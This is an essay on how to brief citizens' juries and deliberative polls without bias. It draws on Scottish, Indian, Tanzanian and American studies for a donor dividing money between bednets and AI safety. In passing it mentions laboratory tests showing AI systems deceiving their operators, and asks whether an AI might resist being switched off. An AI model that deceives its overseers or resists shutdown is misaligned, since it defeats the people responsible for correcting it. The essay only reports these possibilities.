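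Mills noticed something similar but drew a different conclusion. Mills wrote that opponents of wider data use might be at a disadvantage in the argument, but that this probably reflected the wider public debate and so wasn't bias. The donor will face the same question if the case for nets is easier to make than the case for AI safety. If the evidence for nets is better, making the two cases sound equally strong would be false balance. But the briefer should give the AI case more help if the case for nets is easier to make only because malaria is familiar.

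In Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018), *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, jurors were asked each day whether the facilitators or anyone else had tried to influence them. Most saw no evidence of bias. A few doubted the experts' impartiality, and one interpreted the difference in quality between presentations as deliberate manipulation.

By the end, 33 of the 34 jurors supported the use of the records for research. Seventeen had become more willing to share data widely for public benefit, and two had moved towards more control for patients. Clement thought the material leaned towards wider sharing, but jurors could have shifted the same way by learning more about the subject.

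Tully and colleagues describe the use of two juries as another check on bias. It is a weaker check than it seems, because both juries heard the same five witnesses. But the comparison does show how much the result depends on who is on the jury. Ten of the 17 jurors in the first jury would have let local authorities use the records to plan care homes, compared with six of 17 in the second. If the donor ran only one jury, its division of the $10 million might partly reflect a few persuasive members.

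The "independent" reviewers were also not fully separate from the project. Clement worked for the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, which also supplied a witness. Clement also analysed the data, according to *A question for 2 citizens' juries* (Oswald, 2016). These ties probably did no harm, since Clement was the harshest of the three reviewers. Oswald told the audience that organisers can monitor and reduce bias but not eliminate it, and that "every little choice" could introduce some.

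A later jury used the same method but kept better records of what jurors thought. Ford, Oswald and colleagues (2020), in *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?*, asked 18 people in Brighton whether researchers should see the notes that doctors write in patients' files. Five of the seven witnesses were told to inform the jurors without swaying them, and the other two argued for and against sharing. The organisers worried that experts who explain how to use data will make its use seem normal, so they asked one of the neutral witnesses to put hard questions to two of the others. The same step would have helped the Scottish juries, where no one challenged the neutral witness.

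All 18 jurors said that the facilitators had never tried to influence them. Six thought somebody else "perhaps occasionally" had, as would be expected, since two witnesses had the job of persuading them. Fifteen found the information fairly balanced, and the other three thought it favoured using the notes over privacy. At the end, all 18 supported using the notes, six of them strongly. Only three jurors saw a slant, but it was in the direction of the verdict, which is a reason to look at the slides again.

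The Jefferson Center's *Summary of Bias Ratings of Citizens Jury Projects* lists similar ratings from 37 projects between 1981 and 2019, in which jurors said how satisfied they were that the staff had acted without bias. In 29 of them, no juror reported dissatisfaction. The worst result was for a 1995 jury on traffic congestion, where 12.5% were dissatisfied. The question was about the staff, not the witnesses, but such ratings are still useful as a warning sign. If a tenth of the donor's jurors were dissatisfied, something would probably have gone wrong.

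Oswald wants reviewers with no stake in the result, while ClimateXChange wants opposing stakes represented, as on the Scottish Stewarding Board. A disinterested reviewer can judge the whole briefing and has no reason to bargain, but may not know the strongest argument that one side has left out, whereas a partisan will know it and complain. Few people both understand AI risk and have no position on it, so the donor would do best to let both AI camps and a malaria specialist mark up the materials, then ask outsiders, perhaps a judge and a statistician, to sign a form saying whether the changes were fair.

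### The farmers' verdict in Andhra Pradesh

Oswald's juries met in a rich country and mostly reached the conclusions researchers hoped for, unlike Prajateerpu ("people's verdict" in Telugu), a 2001 jury of poor Indian farmers. Prajateerpu is the nearest precedent for asking people in a low-income region to judge a plan that foreign donors support.

The plan was Vision 2020, the Andhra Pradesh government's programme for ending poverty. It called for bigger farms, more machinery and genetically modified crops, and the government expected the share of people living off the land to fall from 70% to 40%. The World Bank had lent money for it. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) supported the state's budget directly and gave the state about 60% of its aid to India. Pimbert and Wakeford, who helped to organise the jury, say in *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge* (2003) that small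 farmers had had little or no say in the plan.

Local groups worried by Vision 2020 suggested the event, and five organisations ran it, including a coalition of local groups, the University of Hyderabad and two British research institutes. Researchers from the university asked community workers across the state for names, then visited the candidates in their villages. They wanted small farmers near or below the poverty line who were open-minded, spoke well and had no close ties to a political party or charity. Of the 19 jurors, 18 were farmers and one was a woman from a town. Fourteen jurors were women, and most of the farmers came from the lowest castes or from tribal peoples.

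The jurors couldn't be expected to read a policy document, so the organisers made three 30-minute films in the style of television news. The first showed the future under Vision 2020, the second showed farmers growing organic crops for export, and the third showed villages that grew most of their own food and traded only what was left over. Thirteen witnesses then defended the three futures. They included a senior official from the state's agriculture department, a government adviser on biotechnology, an employee of the seed company Syngenta and campaigners for organic and local farming. The jurors questioned them for about as long as the witnesses had spoken.

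A five-member oversight panel, led by a retired judge of India's Supreme Court, watched the proceedings and commented every evening. Two of its members had checked the film scripts for fairness. Reporters and silent observers attended parts of the proceedings, and a university team filmed everything.

The jurors could combine parts of all three futures instead of choosing one. Their verdict was close to the third. They opposed the fall from 70% to 40%, the merging of farms, machines that replace labour, and genetically modified crops. They wanted self-reliance, healthy soil and community control over resources.

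Pimbert and Wakeford write in *An introduction to Prajateerpu* that they launched their report in the British Houses of Parliament in March 2002 and paid for one of the jurors, Anjamma, to travel from her village and present the verdict. Members of Parliament asked the minister about British aid to the state. DFID was funding the policy that the jury had rejected, though it hadn't funded the jury itself. Its office in India complained about parts of the report, and a long and sometimes heated argument followed between the department and the two British institutes. That August, an online forum opened the discussion of method to everyone.

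Anyone who disliked the verdict could easily criticise the films. L. David Brown's warning that "balanced" scenarios can still distort a verdict came out of this debate, though Brown was worried about scenarios that obscure the harm to small farmers. A supporter of Vision 2020 could object that the organisers' summaries give a figure for the people who might be hurt only in the government's future, a "potential displacement" of 25 to 30 million. They don't estimate the income or medical care that people might forgo by staying on small farms in the village future.

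The figure is also open to challenge. Three-tenths of the state's 70 million people is 21 million, so the higher number seems to assume that the population would grow. More importantly, the share of people in farming can fall without anyone being driven off the land. Some people would be driven off, but others would be farmers' children who preferred jobs in towns. "Displacement" describes only the first group, and a film that used the word for both would have strongly influenced the verdict.

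The organisers answered that people with different interests had overseen the whole process. The panel had examined the scripts, officials and companies had received as much time as campaigners, and anybody could check the 26 videotapes. The organisers had never aimed for a cross-section of the state, because they wanted to hear from those with the most to lose. When some journalists asked the jurors whether the organisers had coached them, one juror replied, "We will not let anyone tell us what we should say."

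Most of this defends the jurors convincingly. Nineteen people who farm for a living were quite likely to oppose a plan that would take many people like them out of farming, even without coaching. It defends the films less well, because a reporter who watches jurors deliberate can't see what a film's script has left out.

The oversight also had gaps. The Dutch government's aid agency provided 65% of the money, and one of its officials sat on the panel. The charity ActionAid supplied a panel member and one of the three facilitators the panel was supposed to scrutinise. A national biodiversity project helped organise and fund the jury and also supplied a witness. On the other hand, another facilitator worked for a state government programme, and the organisers had invited both DFID and a large Indian tobacco company to join the panel, though neither did.

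DFID's absence mattered later. If its staff had reviewed the scripts beforehand, the organisers could have changed anything they objected to, and DFID could hardly have complained afterwards about scripts it had approved. A funder who stays away can still attack the method if it dislikes the verdict, and it will find something to attack because every jury has flaws. John Gaventa fairly asked whether anyone would have looked for flaws in a verdict that suited the donors, but the flaws could still have been real.

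The donor with $10 million could end up on either side of such a dispute. An AI safety funder might be dismayed if a jury of villagers gave everything to nets, and would soon object that the jurors were poorer than average or that the malaria witness was more likeable. Funders should raise these points before the jury meets, when both should approve the films, the witness list and the way of choosing jurors. The organisers should publish any refusal to take part, and the donor should promise to publish the verdict whatever it is.

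Jurors have more authority on some questions than on others. The farmers knew better than any official whether they wanted to leave the land, but they had no special knowledge of whether rice with added vitamin A is safe, so their opposition to it deserves less weight as evidence about the rice. Similarly, the donor's jurors could speak with authority about how malaria harms them and how much they care about future generations, but not about whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

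The farmers also said they wanted "aid from white people" to reach them and do them good, which none of the scenarios had covered. The donor's participants might well say that neither option is what they need, or that they don't trust whoever will spend the money. A form with two boxes for dollar amounts has no room for such answers. Anjamma travelled to London to give her answer in person, but she never got the chance to debate it with DFID's officials.

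### Juries and assemblies on AI

Oswald's organisation applied its method to AI in February 2019. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two five-day juries in Manchester and Coventry, with 18 members each. The juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. The organisation recruited the witnesses, and three outside reviewers checked all the materials for bias towards either accuracy or explanation.

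Jurors compared three systems in four settings. One system explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, one gave a partial explanation and matched the expert, and one beat the expert but explained almost nothing. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors chose each.

| Setting | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | Almost no explanation, most accurate |
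| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors clearly thought about the settings, since they readily gave up explanations in medicine but were much less willing to do so in criminal justice. But the organisers chose the accuracy figures to make the options clear, and the figures didn't necessarily match real systems. If a system could be both accurate and easy to explain, jurors wouldn't have to choose between the two. Reviewers who look for bias towards one side of a trade-off may never ask whether the trade-off is real. The donor's reviewers could make the same mistake by checking that the briefing is fair to AI safety and to nets while accepting a made-up figure for how much risk the money would remove.

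Citizens' assemblies have since considered AI more broadly, in Belgium in 2024, French-speaking Switzerland in 2025 and Snohomish County, Washington State, in 2026. Their subject is closer to the donor's than patient records are, but most adults in these places already know about AI, so members can notice a gap in the programme. Anyone who wants to copy one of these assemblies in a country like Malawi should first find out who drew up its list of experts and whether members could add to it.

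In 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Choosing witnesses would be harder for that assembly than for any of the juries described here. A few companies hold much of the evidence about pace, such as how much of AI researchers' work AI already does. The employees who know this evidence best may own shares and have a duty of confidentiality. A company could also decline to send anyone and then, like DFID, dispute the verdict.

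Choosing pace as the subject also carries an assumption. If all the witnesses came from laboratories, jury members would hear a lot about the speed of research but little about the slowness of hospitals, courts and schools, which Kapoor and colleagues consider more important. The jury would also need to hear from someone who thinks slowing AI down would lead to more deaths.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI would have a conflict of interest in choosing the experts, even though its 40 members come from many countries, because they would be selecting people to comment on their own published conclusions. The members of Scotland's evidence group were in a similar position, since they both picked witnesses and testified. It would be safer to divide the choice between the rival camps and the jury members, as with the donor's five seats, and to publish the name of every company that refused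 to send someone.

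## How far a briefing changes what people say

How much these safeguards matter depends on how far a briefing changes people's answers. If participants would divide the $10 million the same way after any film, disputes over the script would not matter. In 2015, researchers in Tanzania measured the effect of a film alone and of the same film followed by two days of discussion.

### A film and a discussion in Tanzania

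*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Tanzania, which had recently found large reserves of natural gas off its southern coast and had not decided what to do with the money. Interviewers first questioned 2,001 adults in 200 villages and city blocks. In half of these places, the researchers picked 702 people at random to watch a half-hour film on the arguments for and against various policies. They invited 401 of the viewers, again at random, to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam, and 370 went. Participants alternated between small groups and sessions in which they questioned experts. Some weeks later, interviewers phoned the original sample, including people who had not seen the film, and reached 93% of them.

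One question was whether Tanzanians should pay full price for energy, so that earnings from the gas could fund roads, schools and clinics, or get very cheap electricity. According to the Center for Global Development's *Tanzania Poll Results* (2015), 62% of the control group chose full price, compared with 65% of those who only saw the film and 76% of those who also took part in the discussion. The discussion also reduced support for handing out the money as cash and increased support for spending it on health and education instead of infrastructure. The film alone had no significant effect on opinions about any of the five policy topics.

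Sandefur and colleagues conclude that "deliberation per se" changed people's minds, and information didn't. That conclusion is too strong, because the discussion group, who went to Dar es Salaam, also got a much longer briefing. Experts answered their questions over two days, and those answers are as much a part of the briefing as the film. The researchers call the gains in knowledge statistically indistinguishable when they set out their hypotheses, but in their results they report that knowledge rose by 0.33 standard deviations with discussion and 0.13 with the film alone. Figures in the supplement to the published version, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2022), *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse*, imply that about 85% of the discussion group could say where the gas was, compared with 73% of the film group and 67% of the controls.

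The makers also meant the film to be balanced, and politicians from all three major parties, industry representatives and civil society leaders had approved the script. A balanced film may push some viewers one way and others the opposite way, leaving the average unchanged, so its small effect is weak evidence of what a slanted film would do. The estimates are also imprecise, because only about 300 people saw the film without an invitation to the event. For the group of questions about selling the gas, the film's effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.16 standard deviations to a rise of 0.12, compared with a rise of 0.27 for the discussion group.

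On the question about electricity prices, support for selling the gas also rose in the control group, by almost half as much as in the discussion group. News about the gas might explain this, or the switch from face-to-face interviews to phone calls. Without the control group, the organisers would have credited the event with nearly twice its real effect.

### What the discussion did not change

Participants learned where the gas was, but not how much it was worth. Only about a fifth of people in each arm correctly judged whether the revenue would exceed the whole government budget, and two days of discussion made no difference. This is a problem for the donor, whose question depends on magnitudes. After a good briefing, people might know what AI is and why some researchers worry about it, but still not know whether $10 million is a lot of money for the problem.

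The discussion didn't make people more patient either. About 72% of Tanzanians wanted to spend the gas money sooner rather than later, and neither the film nor the event changed that. Yet people in every arm rated saving some of the money for future generations as important. They seem to have cared about the future but put present needs first when they had to choose. The donor's participants might do the same, so a large vote for nets wouldn't necessarily show that the briefing had failed to explain AI.

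The wording of the questions mattered too. A strong majority said yes when interviewers asked outright whether the gas should make fuel and electricity cheaper, but most people preferred to sell the gas when the question mentioned what the country would give up. This change seems to have had a bigger effect than the half-hour film, so the donor's final question needs as much checking as the briefing.

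It is harder to tell whether participants reasoned their way to new opinions or deferred to the experts in the room. Orthodox economists would welcome some of the changes, which fits either explanation. The researchers also surveyed 124 members of the Tanzanian elite, such as officials and academics. The discussion moved ordinary people towards the elite's opposition to cash payments, but away from the elite's views on selling the gas and international oversight of the money. They clearly weren't copying the national elite on everything, but they could still have been following the particular experts they met. Nobody held a second event with different experts to find out.

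Fishkin, one of the authors, devised the method they were testing. They registered their main measures before the event, which limited their freedom to pick favorable results afterwards. Even so, the paper's abstract says that discussion increased support for limits on government borrowing, though the individual answers show little sign of this. Opposition to borrowing against the gas was 51% among the controls and 53% among participants.

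### Who leads the discussion

The event had 25 small groups of about 15 people, each with a facilitator. The organisers assigned people and facilitators to groups at random, and reshuffled the groups halfway through. They told facilitators to keep their own opinions to themselves and to encourage people to speak. Because the facilitators had answered the policy questions beforehand, Sandefur and colleagues could check whether groups moved towards their facilitator's views.

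Facilitators' own views had no detectable effect on participants' later answers. If one facilitator scored a full point higher than another on a policy scale, their participants' answers differed by about 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Participants also didn't move detectably towards the starting views of the men, the richer members or the better educated in their group, but those estimates are much rougher and don't rule out a sizeable influence.

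Earlier research had found the opposite in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off central Africa that held public meetings about how to use the money it expected from oil. The organisers assigned discussion leaders to meetings at random, so if leaders had no influence, meetings under the same leader should have been no more alike than any others. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) found that, for many of the questions, the leader's identity accounted for more than a third of the variation in the results.

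A leader can affect a result by persuading people, by making them reluctant to voice a view the leader seems to dislike, or by misreporting what the group said. In the Tanzanian study, reluctance and misreporting could have little effect on the results, because participants gave their final answers privately to an interviewer and didn't have to agree with each other. In São Tomé, the results were recorded for the group as a whole, so some of the leaders' influence may have changed what was recorded without changing what anyone believed.

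The two studies also measured influence differently. In São Tomé, any habit that made one leader's meetings resemble each other counted as influence, including a confusing explanation of one option. Each Tanzanian facilitator led only one session on each topic, so the researchers couldn't repeat that comparison. They mainly tested whether people moved towards the facilitator's own opinion. That test would not detect the influence of a facilitator who had no view on cash payments but explained them badly. As a partial check, the researchers looked for differences between groups from any cause, and these were no larger than chance would produce.

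Neither test can detect a lean that all the leaders share, because both compare leaders with each other. Such a lean could easily arise in the donor's project. If the organisers hire 20 graduates from the capital who all use chatbots and think of AI as the future, their groups might all drift the same way, and random assignment would not reveal it.

A citizens' jury is closer to the conditions in São Tomé than a deliberative poll is, because one or two facilitators help the jurors reach a joint verdict. If the donor chooses a jury, each juror should also tell an interviewer in private how they would divide the money. A large gap between the average private answer and the verdict would be a reason to look at how the facilitator ran the last day.

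### Information or discussion

Studies in richer countries disagree about which part of a mini-public changes minds. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment built into a 2002 deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut. The organisers sent the 133 participants briefing papers on whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share some of their property-tax revenue. On the Saturday morning, half the groups discussed the airport and the other half discussed taxes, and then everybody answered questions on both.

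Nearly all the change in opinions on taxes came from the discussion. People who had just discussed taxes moved 0.31 points away from local control and towards voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing, on a scale from −1 to 1. Those who had discussed the airport, and had only the briefing papers and their own conversations to inform them about taxes, hardly moved. After they discussed taxes in the afternoon, they moved by 0.32. Opinions on the airport changed less, and the change seems to have come mostly before the weekend. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer views on the airport. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

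By contrast, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin*, found that members of an Australian jury on an environmental issue changed their attitudes more while receiving information than in the formal discussion that followed. They attribute this largely to "deliberation within", the arguing that people do in their own heads. But the jury had only 12 members and no control group.

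The 47 members of the three Scottish wind-farm juries filled in questionnaires before and after each of the two Saturdays. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of context and the effect of information and deliberation*, also found that the information stage changed jurors' views most. In a presentation on the project, Escobar (2015) reported that juries with a range of views became more moderate, while a less diverse one that had leaned against wind farms from the start became more strongly opposed. Two of the five witnesses were different in one of the towns, so the briefing was not quite the same everywhere.

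These results look contradictory, but the studies drew the line between "information" and "discussion" in different places:

| Study | When participants questioned experts | When opinions moved most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanzania | Discussion stage | Discussion stage |
| New Haven, taxes | Discussion stage | Discussion stage |
| New Haven, airport | Discussion stage | Before the event |
| Australia | Information stage | Information stage |
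| Scotland | Information stage | Information stage |

Except on the airport, opinions moved most in whichever stage let people question experts. Films and papers that people saw or read without that chance changed opinions much less. Perhaps participants need to ask how an argument applies to them before it seems relevant, or perhaps they pay more attention to a person than to a document. Jurors also knew they would have to defend an opinion later, while Tanzanians who only saw the film had no such reason to form one. Five results are too few to establish any of this, and none of the studies tested expert questioning separately from discussion among participants.

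Discussing an issue seems to have an effect beyond that of thinking about it alone. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) recruited several hundred constituents of two American senators to consider immigration policy. Some discussed it online in groups. Others watched the same videos alone and worked through the same trade-offs in a questionnaire, and a control group could watch the videos or skip them. Thinking alone was better than only having access to the information, and group discussion had almost twice the overall benefit of thinking alone. But that benefit was an average over dozens of questions about satisfaction, knowledge, emotions, whether people felt they had changed their minds, and similar measures. The average could therefore rise because people enjoyed the discussion and felt wiser, even if their decisions were no better.

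For the donor, this means an oversight panel that reviews only the film may be checking the least influential part of the briefing. The experts' unscripted answers probably matter more and are the hardest part to check in advance. The organisers could at least record every answer, have both AI camps and the malaria specialist listen to the recordings that evening, and read out any corrections the next morning.

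### Why AI may not be like gas

At the first interview, about nine in ten Tanzanians had heard of the gas discovery, whereas 12% of adults in Malawi have heard of AI. People with no opinion are easier to sway, so a film about AI could have a much larger effect than the Tanzanian film had. The New Haven results fit this. Opinions there moved two or three times as far on the obscure issue as on the familiar one, though this compares only two issues in one city.

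A change of opinion is also harder to interpret when the subject is new. A Tanzanian who went from wanting cheap electricity to wanting clinics had changed their mind, but someone who had never heard of AI and said "half each" in the first interview had no real opinion to change. If the average share for AI safety then falls from 50% to 30%, the donor learns something from the 30% but very little from the fall.

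Tanzanians could check many claims about gas against their own experience. They knew whether cheap electricity would reach a village without a power line, and had their own views on whether officials would steal the money. A group could therefore correct a briefing that got such things wrong. The donor's participants would have little to discuss about AI except the briefing, and if one confident member misunderstood the film, the others might be unable to tell.

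Everyone in the room would have a story about malaria, so discussion might favour the nets because people have more to say about them. If most members of a group also start out preferring nets, they might move further in that direction, like the less diverse Scottish jury. This is speculation, and the opposite could happen. AI would be the new topic that weekend, and people might spend the whole time talking about it. A note-taker in each group could record how long it spent on each option, which would at least show whether nets or AI had dominated the discussion.

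### Briefing people with little schooling

Tanzanian policymakers privately doubted that subsistence farmers could discuss gas policy meaningfully. In the experiment, people who knew little about politics changed their opinions about as much as people who knew a lot, and rich and poor people differed little. Men shifted more than women towards publishing contracts and overseeing the money. The result is encouraging, but it shows only that people with little schooling responded to the event, and a misleading event might have changed their opinions just as much.

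The donor could copy the organisers' methods, which relied on speech throughout. The organisers showed the film to groups of neighbours, and interviewers read every question aloud. To explain a seven-point scale, they described the people at each end and asked respondents where they would place themselves. They also split the final phone survey into several calls because people's attention ran out.

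A film, unlike a leaflet, needs somebody to choose the pictures, and they can change what the words mean. The sentence "some researchers expect AI to become better than people at almost everything" means something different over footage of soldiers than over footage of a nurse with a tablet. An oversight panel that approves only the script will miss this. The safest picture is probably the face of the person speaking, and the film on nets should follow the same rule and not show sleeping children.

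Viewers can't turn back a page, either. The printed passage on probabilities proposed earlier contains six estimates, which is too many to take in by ear. A presenter could say that the middle answer was 30 in 1,000 among the AI experts and 4 in 1,000 among the forecasters, stop for questions, and keep the other figures for anyone who asks.

Translation can change the meaning of a briefing's key words. The Swahili word *uwezekano* can mean either possibility or probability, so a sentence about how likely a catastrophe is may become a statement that one could happen, which even most sceptics would accept. A common Swahili name for AI, *akili bandia*, includes a word that also means "counterfeit". A second translator who hasn't seen the original should translate the text back into English, and the rival camps should read that version too. People can also use objects instead of some of the words.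 The economist Adeline Delavande and the demographer Hans-Peter Kohler asked villagers in Malawi to show how likely something was by putting up to ten beans on a plate. Most gave coherent answers, although ten beans can't show a probability as small as 4 in 1,000.

Live interpreters are harder to check than a translated text. The Global Assembly of 2021 brought 100 people from around the world together online to discuss the climate crisis, with an information booklet as its main briefing. Local organisations, called community hosts, helped the members take part and interpreted for them. A member who couldn't read the booklet depended on the host's account of it, so in effect there were many briefings. The donor would have the same problem if each small group had its own interpreter. Playing every group a recording of the whole session in the local language would remove much of the variation,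 and interpreters would be needed only for questions.

Local presenters know which examples will make sense, and people can interrupt them without embarrassment. But one half of the briefing will come from a health worker who hands out nets, whom people know and trust, and the other half from a stranger from abroad. It would be fairer for the same local person to present both halves, after training from both sides, with the specialists there to answer questions.

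Briefing only the village head and letting the news spread would be a mistake. In *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment in 206 communities in Mozambique, which had also found gas. They compared informing only local leaders with informing citizens too, and with adding public discussion. People became more active in their communities when the information and the discussion reached citizens. When only leaders were informed, they tried to capture more of the benefits for themselves. In Tanzania, too, there was no sign that people who had seen the film or gone to the event told their neighbours what they had learned.

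Armand (2018) reports that the people who had not heard of Mozambique's gas were more often women, young, poor, or from households whose head had little education. If awareness of AI follows the same pattern, the participants who depend most on the briefing will also be the least likely to question an expert in front of the village head. An interviewer could collect their questions in private the evening before, and the moderator could read them out without names.

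## How to test a briefing for bias

An organiser who has consulted both AI camps, trained a local presenter and had the film translated back into English still doesn't know whether the finished briefing is biased. Four tests can help. The easiest takes a few emails and the most demanding needs more than a thousand participants, so it makes sense to start with the easier ones and correct the text before many people see it.

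### Approval by each camp

The briefer sends the concerned account to several concerned researchers, the sceptical account to several sceptics, and the case for bednets to people who distribute them. Each reader answers two questions in writing. Would you be content if a participant heard nothing else about your view? Which missing sentence matters most? *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) quotes a stricter standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted critics to restate a view so well that its holder replies, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". Few briefings will meet that standard, but the second question lets readers suggest their own wording.

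This test catches misquotations, abandoned positions and loaded words, because people quickly notice them in descriptions of their own views. The joint statement by Kokotajlo's and Narayanan's teams shows that rival camps can agree on wording if they want to.

Asking each camp to approve the account of its own view doesn't catch errors that favour that camp. Sceptics, for example, might approve an account that says AI systems never deceive the people who run them, although laboratory tests have shown otherwise. Each camp should therefore also read the other camps' accounts and mark factual errors, without any power to change the arguments. Even if all three camps approve their own accounts, the film can still be biased if one account gets the best speaker and the last word.

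If a camp does not approve the briefing, the briefer should publish that camp's objections beside the text, because a veto would let the camp remove inconvenient facts.

### The ideological Turing test

People sometimes approve a weak version of their own view because it contains nothing false. A harder test compares the briefer's version with one written by a believer. In Alan Turing's test, a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted it on Econlib (2011), after Paul Krugman said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones. Caplan offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. He thought the ability to state opposing views as persuasively as their supporters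 do was a sign of objectivity, but he warned against comparing an expert in one field with an expert in another.

For the donor's project, the briefer and a concerned researcher would each write 300 words on why AI could cause a catastrophe. Other concerned researchers would read both without names and guess which one the concerned researcher wrote. Sceptics would do the same with two versions of the sceptical account. The judges have to hold the view themselves, because someone who dislikes a view may find a caricature of it convincing.

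Early evidence suggested that people fail to write statements their opponents would endorse. Another Econlib post describes a 1972 study in which students who supported the Vietnam War (hawks) and students who opposed it (doves) tried to write statements that hawks would endorse and others that doves would endorse. Hawks rejected more of the hawkish statements written by doves than of those written by hawks, and doves were equally dissatisfied with what hawks wrote for them.

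More recent results look better. Brand and colleagues asked 600 people in Britain for reasons on both sides of Brexit, veganism or Covid-19 vaccination, and 1,200 others rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason passed if people who held the view it supported agreed with it at least as much as they typically agreed with reasons written by their own side. About 54% of the reasons passed for vaccination, 65% for Brexit and 71% for veganism.

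Those rates are less impressive than they look. Non-vegans gave their own side's reasons an average of only 4.49 out of 7, which the researchers rounded to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan's attempt to speak for non-vegans could therefore pass without non-vegans agreeing with it. When a pass required agreement, the rate for those attempts fell from 71% to 32%. The researchers also removed sneers before anyone rated the reasons, although a briefer's contempt would be one of the main things the donor wanted to find. One person had written that opponents of vaccination were "idiots" who expected to become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me".

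Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a study closer to Caplan's idea, because its judges had to spot pretenders. In 2019, a group of 902 American partisans each wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, and half of them were lying. Another 746 people read 16 statements each and earned money for correct guesses. They did no better than chance, even with statements about their own party. One statistical model got about 70% right, so the false statements differed from the true ones in ways that readers missed.

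The writers may simply have understood their opponents, but a commenter on the study objected that anyone can write a paragraph and that a real test needs questions. The sample passage proposed earlier gives each account of AI three sentences, and almost any competent writer could pass at that length. The test is more informative for a long text, or for the presenter who will answer participants' questions. Concerned researchers could question the presenter and one of their own colleagues by text message for half an hour, then vote on which is the colleague.

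The number of judges matters too. If 20 judges were guessing, 15 or more would be right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is good evidence that the briefer's version stands out. But if each judge could spot it 70% of the time, 20 judges would still reach 15 in only about 42% of tests, so a pass by a small panel is weak evidence that the version doesn't stand out. The briefer should also use several pairs of texts, because one believer may write badly.

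Taking the test can change a person's own views. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 participants, mostly students, argue for their own side of an issue or the opposite one, with rewards for arguing well and seeming sincere. Those who wrote for the opposite side moved towards it by about 0.9 standard deviations, and most of that shift remained some weeks later. Only 52 people were in the writing part of the study, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Drafting the other side's case might help a one-sided briefer, but the donor shouldn't assume that a neutral briefer will still be neutral after a month of writing as a believer.

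A briefer can pass as a member of either camp and still write a biased briefing. The test shows whether someone can state a view, but not whether the view is true, how much space it deserves, or whether the briefing left out topics such as clinics and clean water.

### Asking participants whether they felt pushed

Participants can report pressure that experts overlook. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and the state commissioned a survey for use in its legal case. Interviewers asked Americans whether they would vote for a programme to prevent another such spill if it cost their household a stated amount. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), several of whom worked on the survey, describe its 18-month development in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. Almost half of each 40-minute interview was information about the spill, the programme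 and the payment, so the survey also served as a briefing.

The researchers wanted to avoid wording that respondents would see as promoting the interests of oil companies, the government or environmentalists. Reviewers criticised drafts with this in mind. Interviewers also asked respondents who they thought was sponsoring the study, to see whether they named one party more than the others. This question is useful because people may not want to tell a polite interviewer that the interview was slanted, but they can guess at a sponsor without accusing anyone.

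The donor can't copy the question exactly, because the briefing should already say who paid for it. An interviewer could instead ask, "Which answer do you think would please the people who made the film?" If guesses split fairly evenly between AI safety and nets, the tone probably has no obvious lean. If 70% say AI safety, the briefer should find out why. The interviewer should then ask directly whether anything in the briefing seemed meant to push the participant, in which direction, and at what moment.

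Participants can feel pushed by a fair briefing, or not feel pushed by a biased one. Someone already certain that nets are the better choice may hear a fair account of AI as a sales pitch. Leaving out an argument doesn't make anyone feel pushed, and the ratings that participants give after deliberative polls have the same problem. In the Alaskan survey, more than nine in ten respondents had already heard of the spill and could compare the interview with what they knew, but most of the donor's participants couldn't make that kind of comparison.

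The same survey asked what people believed they were voting for. Although the programme covered only Prince William Sound in Alaska, 10% thought it would also directly protect other parts of the United States, and another 6% weren't sure. Questions like this reveal misunderstandings that participants wouldn't experience as pressure. The donor's interviewers should ask what participants thought the AI money would pay for, since anyone who answers "catching thieves" has voted on a different programme from the one offered.

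When the Alaskan researchers had no good reason to prefer one of two designs, they deliberately chose the one that would produce the lower figure. For example, they showed no pictures of oiled birds and counted "don't know" as a vote against the programme. That made sense for a study whose critics would say the figure was too high. The donor has no equally cautious direction to err in, because every dollar taken from AI safety goes to nets.

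### Rival briefings, randomly assigned

These three tests rely on what people notice. To measure how a briefer's choices affect the answers, the donor needs at least two briefings. A team led by a concerned researcher writes one, and a team led by a sceptic writes the other. Both teams cover AI safety and nets, work from the same evidence file, and aim to write the fairest briefing they can. The organisers then randomly assign participants to the briefings. Any difference in the answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the briefings or from how the organisers delivered them.

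Suppose the final question is whether at least half of the $10 million should go to AI safety, and that 50% would say yes after one version and 60% after the other. The number of people needed for each version is roughly

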